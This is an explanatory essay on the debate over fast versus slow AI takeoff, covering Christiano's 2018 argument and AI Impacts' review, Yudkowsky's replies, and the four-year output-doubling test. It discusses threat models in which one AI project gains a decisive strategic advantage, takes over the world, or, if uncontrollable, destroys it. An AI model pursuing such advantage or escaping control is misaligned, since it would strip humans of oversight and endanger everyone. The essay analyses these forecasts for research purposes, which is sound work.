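# The 2018 argument that AI capability would arrive continuously through useful intermediate systems

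## The dispute over fast and slow AI takeoff, and its terms

People who expect artificial intelligence to transform the world disagree about the years just before it does. Some expect a long approach, in which powerful but lesser systems upset economies and governments before anyone builds one that can transform everything. Others expect a short approach, in which AI remains a modest influence, though perhaps a much-discussed one, until shortly before the transformation. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, and AI Impacts, a small group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, separately published arguments for the long approach. Much of the later debate has responded to them.

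### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A system that could learn an accountant's job and then a chemist's, from the materials people learn from, would be AGI, unlike a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

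Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. For example, Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

Gross world product, the total value of what the world's economies produce in a year, is the most common measure of the size of the transformation. Alexander (2022) writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that it now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.

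"Discontinuity" has a narrower meaning, which comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). It is a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. AI Impacts measures the size of the jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ratings of chess programs, for example, jumped by a bit over five years' worth in 2007. The group admits that drawing the trend line takes judgment, and it excludes measures that have only just risen from zero, since every measure does that once. Katja Grace, who led the work, later added that she had in mind one system doing much better than the system before it. A sudden spurt during a single system's training counts only if the finished system is far better than its predecessor.

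A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A government would have one if its AI could disable every rival's weapons before anyone fired them. The advantage depends on what the rivals have. Christiano thought that the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee, a system one evolutionary step short of human generality but built to be useful, would almost certainly give such an advantage to whoever had it in the world of 2018. It presumably would not do so in a world already full of systems nearly as good.

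### Three meanings of "fast"

When people call a takeoff fast, they may mean that progress breaks from its trend, that the takeoff takes little calendar time, or that it comes soon. A forecast can include any one of these claims without the other two.

A break from trend is easy to confuse with fast progress, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, is largely an attempt to distinguish the two. Suppose a score has risen by ten points a year and a new system adds sixty overnight. That is a discontinuity of six years, even if the score then goes back to rising ten points a year. Now suppose the score doubles every month, as it always has. No release departs from the trend, yet after a year the score is about four thousand times higher. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is hardly higher or lower than the point a millimetre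 away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

The distinction weakens AI Impacts' inference, which it qualifies with "arguably", that one party can gain a decisive strategic advantage only through a large discontinuity. If the curve is steep enough, a project two months ahead of its nearest rival may hold an overwhelming lead even though neither project departed from the trend. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) concedes that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she finds it less likely.

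Some proponents of fast takeoff never liked the word "discontinuity". Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with the fast view. He said that people usually attach the label to misreadings of his position. He expected that different groups would build systems in different ways, and that occasionally a new system would come online with a far steeper learning curve than any before it. Each curve might be smooth on its own. But a new system that overtook everything else in an afternoon would still be a discontinuity by Grace's definition, so their disagreement is partly about wording.

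In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed in clock time. As Kokotajlo summarises it for AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff has a gap of perhaps a few years between AI that is very powerful and AI that is incredibly powerful, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. The mismatch has annoyed people ever since. In the title of a September 2024 LessWrong post, the writer Raemon calls "slow" takeoff a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually".

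Raemon's "faster" refers to calendar time. Christiano headed one part of his essay with the claim that slower takeoff means faster progress, because on his view AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky thought this disingenuous. The claim is true if one counts backward from the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because in a slow takeoff AI has already mattered for years by that date, and in a fast one it hasn't. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so if one counts forward from today, AI may well change the world later on their view. Someone who expects an abrupt transformation in 2030 and someone who expects a gradual one between 2035 and 2040 can each correctly call the other's future slower, the first by counting forward from today and the second by counting backward from superintelligence.

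### The exchange from 2008 to 2021

The argument began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. They disagreed about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions over decades and no single moment at which it happened. Yudkowsky expected a passage to superintelligence that might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, record that the two argued the matter again in person in June 2011 and that Hanson returned to it in a 2014 post. Hanson thought that the first AIs would be digital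 copies of human brains, but machine learning then advanced much faster than brain copying did. Alexander suggests that this made Hanson's position less relevant and that Christiano took over as the main defender of the gradual view.

AI Impacts put up its page on 23 February 2018. The next day Grace announced it in a blog post and Christiano published his own essay, Christiano (2018), *Takeoff speeds*. Grace wrote that he had had "basically the same idea at the same time". She had started her collection of arguments because the debate had changed few minds and much of the evidence lived in private conversations. Under the forum copy of her post, *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, one reader reported moving strongly towards continuous takeoff, "from a position of ignorance". MIRI's side offered only quick comments. Fourteen months later a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were, and added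 that the longer none appeared, the less weight the fast view deserved on authority alone. A member of MIRI's staff answered that its researchers had not found the time and that nobody should take their silence for agreement. In 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in a chat window, disputing nearly all of it. The two also argued on a Discord server on 14 September 2021, in the discussion on which the retrospective *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* is based. They spent most of it trying to find out where they differed. About three months later they settled on one bet, over how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

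### Why people cared

In a slow takeoff, as Alexander describes it, it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns desperate. Researchers can study systems slightly weaker than humans, see how they misbehave and try again, and governments have time to get involved. The drawback is that nobody is in charge, because the result comes from competition among many firms and states. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, so the methods for making AI safe have to be ready beforehand, without any trial and error on systems of the relevant kind. However, whoever builds the first such system controls what happens next and doesn't have to persuade a legislature. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have reason to work on policy and institutions, while people who expect a fast one have reason to work on the technical theory now. This mattered a great deal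 to a small field deciding how to use its money and its few researchers. AI Impacts similarly concludes that planning for a single decisive "deployment" of AI makes sense roughly to the extent that a discontinuity is likely.

Christiano said that some people were imagining AGI strategies in a world that looks like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He was imagining a world where everything is already going crazy.

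Yudkowsky doubted that people would learn anything from the craziness. He pointed to Covid, which was in plain view and fairly predictable from one wave to the next, yet governments did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. This seems a fair warning against assuming that visible upheaval brings a sensible response, though it doesn't show that years of warning are no better than none. Change may also come gradually enough for people to get used to each step. A gradual takeoff is not obviously safer, either. Raemon, whom Alexander quotes at length, found it potentially more frightening because no one can plan carefully on the assumption that the strategic situation will stay the same until the plan is ready.

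The two camps' probabilities are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Christiano told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In a later comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised that to between 40 and 50%, by his own four-year and one-year test. He said almost all of this probability was in scenarios where the economy only just misses the test. His probability for truly abrupt scenarios had kept falling and was below 10%. When Alexander checked the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4% after the 2021 debate. In a small survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 over the same debate, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

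Christiano expected an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI helps to develop better AI and each improvement speeds up the next, and he wrote that this would lead to "runaway growth". He regarded it as another, faster step in the acceleration already seen in economic history. He disagreed with the fast view about what would happen before then. On that view, as he described it, growth in world output would leap from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%, whereas he expected it to reach something like 50% first.

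This description did not match Yudkowsky's view. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, without a year of 3,000% growth first. He thought gross world product tends to stay on trend, and he took no comfort from its steadiness. He and Christiano therefore disagree partly about which measure should be smooth. This also explains much of their difficulty in 2021 in agreeing on predictions for the next five years. As Alexander observes, steady growth that continues and steady growth that ends in catastrophe look the same until the catastrophe.

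## Christiano's argument that useful weaker systems come first

Christiano's case for a long approach begins with an ordinary fact about making things: a bad version is easier to build than a good one. In the short post that accompanied his essay, he reduced the case to that fact and one further claim, that a "crappier" AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. The essay supplies the remaining steps. In numbered form, Christiano argues roughly as follows:

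1. It is easier to make a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself, so somebody will make a slightly worse AI before anybody makes an incredibly intelligent one.
2. The slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with growth nearly as fast and military power nearly as great.
3. People want profit and advantage, so they will build and use the slightly worse AI as soon as it repays its cost.
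4. Very large effects on the world therefore come before the largest ones.

The same argument applies to the slightly worse AI. Something a little worse must have come before it too, with slightly smaller effects, and so on back to the translation programs and image classifiers of 2018. AI's capabilities and effects would therefore grow gradually, and the economy would not go directly from looking normal to containing an AI that can take over the world.

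### Why the claim about impact carries the weight

"Slightly worse" could mean that slightly less money, time or insight went into the system. Hardly anyone would dispute that such a system comes first, but its effects might be much smaller. "Slightly worse" could also mean that the system has slightly smaller effects. Then the claim about impact is true by definition, but it is unclear whether such a system is enough easier to build for somebody to have it well before the stronger one. On both readings, the argument needs effects to rise fairly evenly as the inputs rise. Someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the conclusion, even if many crude precursors appear.

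Yudkowsky doubted Christiano's argument that useful weaker systems come first. The transcript of his response, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), prints passages of Christiano's essay beside his objections. He granted that every system has precursors, but he called the step from precursors to impact "massively invalid". He argued that an AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the finished system's intelligence, and may not have even a tenth of its effect. He challenged Christiano to name a forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today. He asked the same about Bitcoin: which digital currency, launched a year earlier with almost the same ideas, handled a tenth as many transactions? He thought a small change could produce a large one at several points on the path from technology to thinking ability to effects on the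 world.

These examples count against any general rule that a nearly complete design has nearly complete effects. I think they are weaker against Christiano, because his claim is about the effects themselves. Bitcoin's key idea may have arrived all at once, but the money involved grew gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes cryptocurrency in 2010 as still small and hard to use, and says it took until about 2020 to become the next big thing. Yudkowsky could answer that Bitcoin needed millions of people to adopt it, whereas the AI he fears would not need customers.

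Christiano argues that the profit motive makes effects rise evenly. People who build a technology work hard to make it more useful, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will make it. Measures that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. He explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans this way, since evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology.

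This explanation fails if nobody is trying to build AGI. AGI might then emerge as a side effect of other work, and its usefulness would be one of those neglected measures that can jump suddenly. Christiano replied that he expects people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily. Yudkowsky said he had never thought AGI would be a side effect either, because it is easier to build on purpose than by accident. But he expected the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, because the gap between a prototype and a commercial product is so large. Both men therefore expect people to aim at AGI, but they disagree about how much the earlier attempts will change the world. A system that never leaves the laboratory gives little support to Christiano's argument, because it hardly affects world output.

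### Where the burden of proof lies

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Christiano's essay treats smooth change as the default and then only has to weaken the arguments against it. Christiano takes up the arguments for fast takeoff one at a time, and several of his answers repeat his basic argument on a smaller scale. He argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, and that an AI that takes an intermediate time to put to work will come before one that people can put to work very quickly. He also argues that if universality, the ability to go on learning without a fixed ceiling, is so helpful, designers will build it into early systems even if that makes them slower or more expensive. He sees no particular reason to expect a single missing ingredient.

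Christiano then considers whether many weak arguments for fast takeoff might add up to a strong one. He thinks they don't, because each is perfectly consistent with continuous change. Yudkowsky asked what people would make of an essay that did the reverse, assuming fast takeoff throughout and showing, argument by argument, that the case for slow takeoff might fail.

I think he has a point, at least about how the evidence adds up. A fact can be consistent with a hypothesis and still count against it, if the rival hypothesis made that fact more likely. Christiano himself reasons this way about human evolution, saying that the prior probability of his own explanation limits how far anyone should update. If his explanation had an even chance beforehand, the sudden rise of humans can at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy. That is a modest update, but four independent facts of that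 strength would multiply the odds by sixteen.

The basic argument therefore needs its own support, and Christiano appeals to history. In the companion post he says it "seems to have a great historical track record". As Alexander notes, he gives few specifics, and other people have had to collect the examples.

### The $X and $X/2 argument

Christiano states the profit premise most clearly when he considers whether one enormous training run could produce a system far better than anything before it. Training is the expensive stage in which a developer fits a model to data. Christiano argues that if $X is enough to pay for an AGI capable of world conquest, then six months earlier some investor would very probably have found it worthwhile to spend $X/2 on one that could "merely radically transform the world", and would have collected "absurd profits" in the meantime.

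The earlier investment could pay off even if the weaker AI had only a small effect on world output. For illustration, suppose X is $100 billion, so the earlier investor needs $50 billion. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If the weaker AI raised it by just 1%, it would add about $500 billion over the six months, and its owner could recover the whole investment by keeping a tenth of that. An AI that fits the phrase "radically transform" would presumably raise output by much more than 1%.

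Christiano's argument assumes that if a large profit were available, someone would already have taken it. If one project went from nothing to world domination, everyone else must have passed up an enormous profit six months earlier. He applies the same reasoning to military power. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have spent less, earlier, to get a pretty large military advantage, and then used it to take the later project's property.

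Each step covers only six months. Repeating it gives $X/4 one year before, $X/8 eighteen months before, and $X/256 four years before. If X is $100 billion, the last figure is about $390 million. The argument therefore supports a ramp several years long only if systems costing a small fraction of the final one would already be worth building and selling, and each halving of the budget loses only part of the value. This is the same as the earlier claim about impact, with dollars as the input.

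Yudkowsky's main reply was that the passage assumes everything in dispute. If the technology, the thinking ability it produces, and the world's response are all smooth, then of course a more primitive version would make a lot of money. He also raised a separate objection, that Christiano's argument assumes investors can all safely use the most powerful AI they can build. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to transform the world quickly, against the resistance of human bureaucracies, would be powerful enough to destroy the world if its makers had failed to make it controllable. Sensible owners would therefore forgo the enormous profits and hold the system back until they could do something that prevented the world from ending.

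I think this objection works better against the argument's timing than against its economics. Some owners might well hold back, but the argument requires only one who doesn't, and Yudkowsky himself expected somebody less cautious to go ahead if the cautious waited much longer than six months. He also accepted that a firm might make a lot of money by using precursor technology to sell a superhuman translator for six months. He didn't think this would matter, because it wouldn't double the world economy and everyone would still die.

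Christiano allows for one kind of exception in principle, though he thinks it is rare. If a project has a fixed cost equal to a significant share of world output, and nobody can trade that cost off against anything else, there may be no half-price version to build first. The first version could then be much better than its predecessors.

### The four-year test

The premises give an order of events but no dates. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano took "before" to mean five years before, when the argument did not rule out five days. But Christiano had predicted that there would be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. This report follows Kokotajlo in reading the prediction to mean that the slower doubling must finish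 before the faster one begins.

For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, uses "transformative AI" for AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30% a year. So even the four-year doubling in Christiano's test would nearly reach the growth rate in Cotra's definition.

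The table shows three imaginary economies up to the first year in which output doubles. The middle column gives the factor by which output grew in the four years before that year.

| Growth in successive years (%) | Growth factor over the four years before the doubling | Four-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 9, 16, 28, 50, 100 | 2.43 | passes |
| 3, 5, 10, 30, 100 | 1.55 | fails |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 90, 100 | 2.08 | passes |

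The economy in the middle row fails the test although its growth rises every year. It would grow by 10% one year and 30% the next, faster than anything in modern experience, before the year in which it doubled. Most of its people would not say that the change came out of nowhere. The test is strict because growth can accelerate visibly for several years and still count as a fast takeoff. If the growth rate multiplies by the same factor every year until it reaches 100%, that factor has to stay below about 2.2, so an economy whose growth rate doubles each year passes but one whose rate triples fails.

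The economy in the bottom row passes although its growth jumps from 3% to 90% in a single year, because 90% is nearly a doubling. The test measures only the total growth before the first one-year doubling, not how evenly it came. Christiano's remark about eight-year and two-year doublings does rule out this economy, since eight years at 3% multiply output by only about 1.27. It also narrowly rules out the top row, where the eight years before the last two multiply output by 1.91 if growth was 3% before the sequence begins. An economy that meets both conditions comfortably would double over eight years, then four, then two, then one, with yearly growth of roughly 9, 19, 41 and 100%. That is close to what Christiano had in mind, since he expected AI to continue hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* labels such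 trends "continuous, but fast".

Christiano meant the threshold to be beyond any historical precedent. Kokotajlo checked this against estimates of gross world product going back to prehistory and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, when every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, when every earlier doubling had taken more than 24,000 years, though the figures for that period are sparse. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the precedents. He was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would show smaller accelerations, but said a fourfold change would still not look very strange.

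Yudkowsky expected the world to fail this test, but only on a stretched reading. If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first year in which world output doubles, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. He thought this was "massively overdetermined", meaning that several separate reasons led to it, but he didn't think the wording conveyed his view.

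### Why years and not days

In the 2021 chat, Christiano explained why he expected the slow doubling to take years. He said that AI systems in any given field gradually become more useful until their output is comparable to what people produce. He estimated the length of takeoff from how long AI would then take to become "twice as impactful", which he put at something like a year rather than weeks. Progress at that point should be about as fast as it was before, unless research spending is rising much faster by then.

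A toy economy shows how this relates to the test. Suppose people produce a constant 100 units a year, and AI's output starts tiny and multiplies by a fixed factor each year. If AI's output triples each year, the total cannot double within a year until AI produces as much as people do, when the total goes from 200 to 400. By then the total has already climbed from about 101 to 200 in four years, so this economy is almost exactly on the borderline. If AI's output grows twelvefold each year, the year that takes AI from 10 units to 120 doubles the total from 110 to 220, after an earlier rise of only 10%. In this toy economy, a takeoff is slow if AI's output grows less than about threefold a year while it is catching up with people. Christiano's figure of one doubling a year is well below that rate, while a doubling every few weeks is far above it.

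The model is crude because people and machines usually work together, so a shortage of one holds back the other. But it shows which quantity the argument depends on. Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI only once its capability was doubling every ten seconds, when it could overtake them while doubling still took a year. He compared the fast view to predicting that human culture would be infinitely fast when it overtook biological evolution. The obvious prediction, he said, is that culture overtakes evolution when the two are equally fast.

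Yudkowsky asked when in our ancestors' history their intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress at all, and asked what the graph's vertical axis would be. He was imagining people shepherding odd prototypes along until the world ends, and he was not sure that "roughly as fast as the humans" meant anything in that scenario. Christiano suggested some measures, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a given task is falling. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure but was not convinced that it was relevant to anything important.

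This exchange leaves Christiano's argument reasonable but incomplete. If AI's usefulness has been rising at a moderate pace, and nothing changes that pace as AI reaches human level, then takeoff lasts years. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff has to explain why the pace would change. But Christiano's argument relies on the pace of usefulness, and in 2021 he agreed that coding assistants, his own example, were not yet useful. He was extrapolating from models' smooth improvement with scale to growth in economic value, which had hardly begun.

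### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

The heading of the essay's first argument holds only if one fixes the date of superintelligence and counts backward from it. Yudkowsky objected that nobody is entitled to fix the date, because when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. He thought an accurate graph would show the slow-takeoff curve starting to rise a little before the fast-takeoff curve peaks, then climbing gradually to a later peak.

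Christiano's test shows why the two beliefs go together. If the growth rate multiplies by the same factor every year, an economy that passes the test needs more than four years to get from 3% growth to 100%. It can pass more quickly only if the growth rate jumps, as in the bottom row of the table. Yudkowsky asked in 2021 whether the prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025. Christiano said he would have been wrong if that meant something like a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, but not if it only meant that things felt crazy. So a person who accepts his premises can look at a calm world and conclude that superintelligence is probably still some years away, while a person who rejects them can't conclude this and might reasonably expect it sooner. Yudkowsky seems right that the heading makes the slow view sound more impatient than it usually is,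 but the heading does correct the misreading that a slow takeoff leaves more years of ordinary life before AI matters.

### Nuclear weapons, and the one-third chance

Christiano conceded that his argument has failed at least once, and he called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to its historical record. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains much of the reason. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that even the worst first nuclear weapon would be far more explosive than any known chemical weapon. A slightly worse atomic bomb, which someone could have built a little earlier, would have done far less damage and probably would not have exploded.

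Nuclear weapons were the exception, but someone who understood the physics could have made a very good argument in advance that they would bring a leap. Christiano said he would be pretty persuaded if the arguments for fast takeoff were anywhere near as strong, but he didn't yet find any of them convincing. He also suspected that he had not understood the core of the fast view and that his list of arguments might be missing it.

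Requiring an excellent argument is reasonable for anyone who wants to be confident of a leap in AI capability. But before physicists understood fission, nobody could have made an excellent argument that bombs would leap in power, and they still did. No theory of intelligence in 2018 was nearly as developed as nuclear physics was by 1940, so the lack of an equally good argument about AI is weaker evidence against a leap than it looks.

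Christiano never claimed to have ruled out a leap. Alexander reports that he gave fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, which fits a comment in which Christiano put about 30% on economic output doubling in one year without first doubling over four years. In the same comment, he put 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. He gave similar odds to several other strange outcomes, including no explosive growth and a single power halting economic growth before the four-year doublings begin. Because of these other outcomes, the slow takeoff he is famous for defending gets rather less than the two-thirds that the one-in-three figure seems to imply.

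## AI Impacts' review of the arguments for a sudden jump

AI Impacts came to much the same conclusion as Christiano, but reasoned from how technology usually progresses rather than from what firms and investors would do. It first considered the chance of a large jump in a technology nobody knew anything particular about, which it took to be quite low. It then went through the reasons people give for thinking that AGI is unlike other technologies, and was not persuaded that any of them should raise that estimate.

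Under this method, an argument has to show that AGI is much more likely to arrive in a jump than an ordinary technology is. Showing that a jump is possible isn't enough, since almost any technology could arrive that way. If the starting chance is 2%, for example, an argument that doubles the odds raises it only to about 4%.

### How the group sizes a jump

AI Impacts counts a jump as large if a single advance is worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. In 2018 it had verified about five such cases and knew of several other likely ones, though it had not finished looking. It considered only measures that people would naturally choose and want to improve. Narrow measures jump more easily than broad ones. When Apple releases a new version of its operating system, the number of people using that version leaps, while the number using any operating system hardly changes. The group also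 ignored measures that nobody was working on, since these might soar if a rich person took an interest, which would not be evidence about technology.

The 2007 chess example, a jump worth a little over five years of progress, shows how jumps are measured. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes their ratings on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger program odds of about ten to one. The size of a jump in years is the unexpected gain divided by the normal yearly gain, which is the slope of a line drawn through the earlier ratings. If the best program normally gained 50 points a year, an unexpected gain of 250 points would equal five years of progress.

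The figure is less solid than it looks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which covers the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, reports a jump of four years of progress in 2008. Some of it came from better computers, because the association moved some programs to a faster machine just as a new program, Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time, which is more than two years of progress at an assumed 50 points a year. However, two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a huge jump, so the new software mattered too. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), a blog post about computer chess, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman helped produce the leap by field-testing changes to how the program evaluates positions.

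The choice of scale can matter even more. A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33, and a gain of 250 points multiplies them by about 4.2. Someone who measured progress in odds, and assumed they would keep rising each year by as much as in the latest year, would count the 250-point jump as about 13 years of progress, enough to count as large. Nobody with thirty years of chess ratings would assume this, because it fits the earlier record badly. But many AI abilities have short, noisy records, which make the scale much harder to choose.

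### The eleven arguments

The table gives each argument in brief, with the group's verdict.

| Argument | Why AGI might arrive in a jump | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid variation | Humans far outdid their close relatives after little evolutionary change | Weak, though research could make it compelling |
| Brain scaling | Somewhat bigger brains seem to bring much greater ability, so more hardware might too | Weak, though research could make it compelling |
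| Intelligence explosion | AI helps to improve AI, so progress feeds on itself | The counterargument prevails for now |
| One algorithm | A single simple idea may be enough for general intelligence | Weak |
| Deployment scaling | Copying the first AGI costs very little | Rests on a confusion |
| Train versus test | Hardware that can find and train an AGI can run vast numbers of them | Weak, but the group may have missed a stronger form |
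| Starting high | The first AGI may do very well on important measures from the outset | Unlikely for any technology |
| AlphaZero | A recent game-playing system may already have been a jump | No investigation yet |
| Uneven skills | An AI able to replace a person will be far better than people at some things | Countered, unless such jumps turn out to be common |
| Payoff thresholds | Smooth technical progress may bring a sudden rise in value | Weak |
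| Human-competition threshold | A slight edge over people may be worth far more than near-equality | Weak, unless the range of human ability is very narrow |

### Bigger brains and self-improving AI

The brain-scaling argument rests on the premise that brain size is the main difference between humans and their hominid relatives. If so, a modest increase in size made humans enormously more capable. Brain size also seems to correlate with intelligence among people, and small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some skills, such as devising new theories in physics. Giving an AI system more hardware might therefore improve it disproportionately.

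AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware brought such gains, developers would be running enormous amounts of it well before AI reached human level, leaving little room for a final jump. A jump would require these gains to become available suddenly, for instance through a new algorithm. Like Christiano, the group also doubts that evolution was selecting for the things people now excel at.

AI Impacts could change its mind if there were evidence that individual humans are radically better than apes at some kind of thinking that evolution may have been favouring, or that this individual ability, rather than the sharing of inventions across a population, explains human success. Findings on how closely brain size tracks particular skills could also change its mind.

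Its answer depends on developers knowing how much hardware helps. They might underestimate this for years, then decide to spend more, and capability could jump without any new algorithm. By 2019 some people at MIRI, including Soares, suspected that the field might already have an overhang, a stock of hardware that a new idea could exploit at once. AI Impacts planned a section on jumps that come from hardware, but its page still describes that section as forthcoming. The omission matters because the group says that if the right algorithm already exists, the remaining step is probably to gather enough hardware to run it.

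According to the intelligence-explosion argument, human brains produce most of the world's inventions, but those inventions do little to improve brains. AI, however, could work on improving AI. This feedback loop might start once AI matched people at AI development, perhaps well before anyone recognised it as human-level in general. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might look much like one from the outside.

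AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are everywhere but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate. It would reconsider given a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models of the relationships involved that implied very fast growth.

A simple model shows why the mere existence of a loop settles so little. Suppose AI's research ability grows at a rate proportional to that ability raised to some power r. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the doubling before it:

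- At r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.
- At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- At r = 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first takes a year, the whole endless series would finish within about 15 years.
- At r = 1.5, each takes about 29% less time, and the series would finish in under three and a half years.

Ability would reach some physical limit before the end of the last two series. Still, AI helps to improve AI in all four cases, and the outcomes range from a gradual slowdown to an explosion, so the group is right to ask for numbers. Its appeal to other feedback loops is weaker, because it gives no reason to think that AI research has the same returns as those loops. The review's conclusion doesn't depend on this point, however. Christiano expected an intelligence explosion and still thought that AI would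 transform the economy gradually before it.

### Copies of the first AGI

Deployment scaling is the idea that developing one AGI takes enormous effort but making another takes almost none, so a huge number could exist soon after the first. That would look like a leap in the world's total intelligence.

AI Impacts thinks this argument rests on a confusion. Nearly every product takes great effort to develop and much less to reproduce, and people can copy software without building a factory. If easy copying caused jumps, jumps would be common. They are rare because each new product usually replaces a slightly worse one that also exists in many copies. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was nearly as good, so people have little reason to switch quickly.

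Suppose a million machines each run a system that produces nine-tenths of one worker's output, and an upgrade raises that to a whole worker's. Total output rises from 900,000 workers' worth to a million, or about 11%. If the older system was so unreliable that nobody ran it, output goes from nothing to a million workers' worth at once. Copying makes both changes bigger, and they differ only because people were already using the predecessor in the first case. AI Impacts accepts this. It says that if somebody wrote human-level AGI software in 2018, it might spread very quickly, but only because the software itself would already be a huge discontinuity. The group thinks the copying argument would matter only alongside some other large jump.

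The train versus test argument is a more specific version. Developers use computing power to search for a good design, to train a particular system and to run the finished system. If each of these takes much less computing power than the one before, a developer who has just found and trained an AGI will have enough hardware to run many copies. For instance, if training occupied a cluster of computers for months and one copy needed a ten-thousandth of that cluster, the developer could run 10,000 copies on the day training ended.

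The group gives the same reply, that all these copies would replace somewhat worse software. To cause a jump, the search would have to find a design much better than usual, or a first AGI that was already very powerful. The group is less sure here and thinks it may not have understood a stronger form of the argument. A stronger form might be that the previous system may belong to somebody else. A developer with 10,000 copies of a slightly better system might gain a lot on rivals who have used their hardware for training and have little left to run anything. That would be a jump in one firm's position, whereas the review is mostly about jumps for the world as a whole.

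### The first of its kind

The "starting high" argument is that a jump could occur in a measure's first rise from zero, which AI Impacts' counting rule ignores. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, which is of no interest. But it also raised the greatest joy a roller coaster had ever caused from zero to some positive amount, and the rule puts no limit on how large that first amount can be. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was 40 feet wide. AGI might similarly begin at a high level on something that matters.

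A sudden jump might be more likely for AGI than for a roller coaster. AGI would be a very new kind of technology, so it might begin progress on measures that nobody has tracked. Its mature form would be enormously important, so perhaps its first form would be too. Some people also think that AGI can't come in versions that work badly. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand this claim well enough to explain it, but guesses the idea may be that a partial AGI would be as useless as half a word processor.

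The group answers that an important measure nearly always belongs to a broader one that people were already improving. If AGI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionise the economy, an older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also change suddenly. A high starting point that doesn't change any broader measure is unimportant, like the width of the aeroplane. The group adds that humans are a lesser form of general intelligence, which shows that weaker versions can work.

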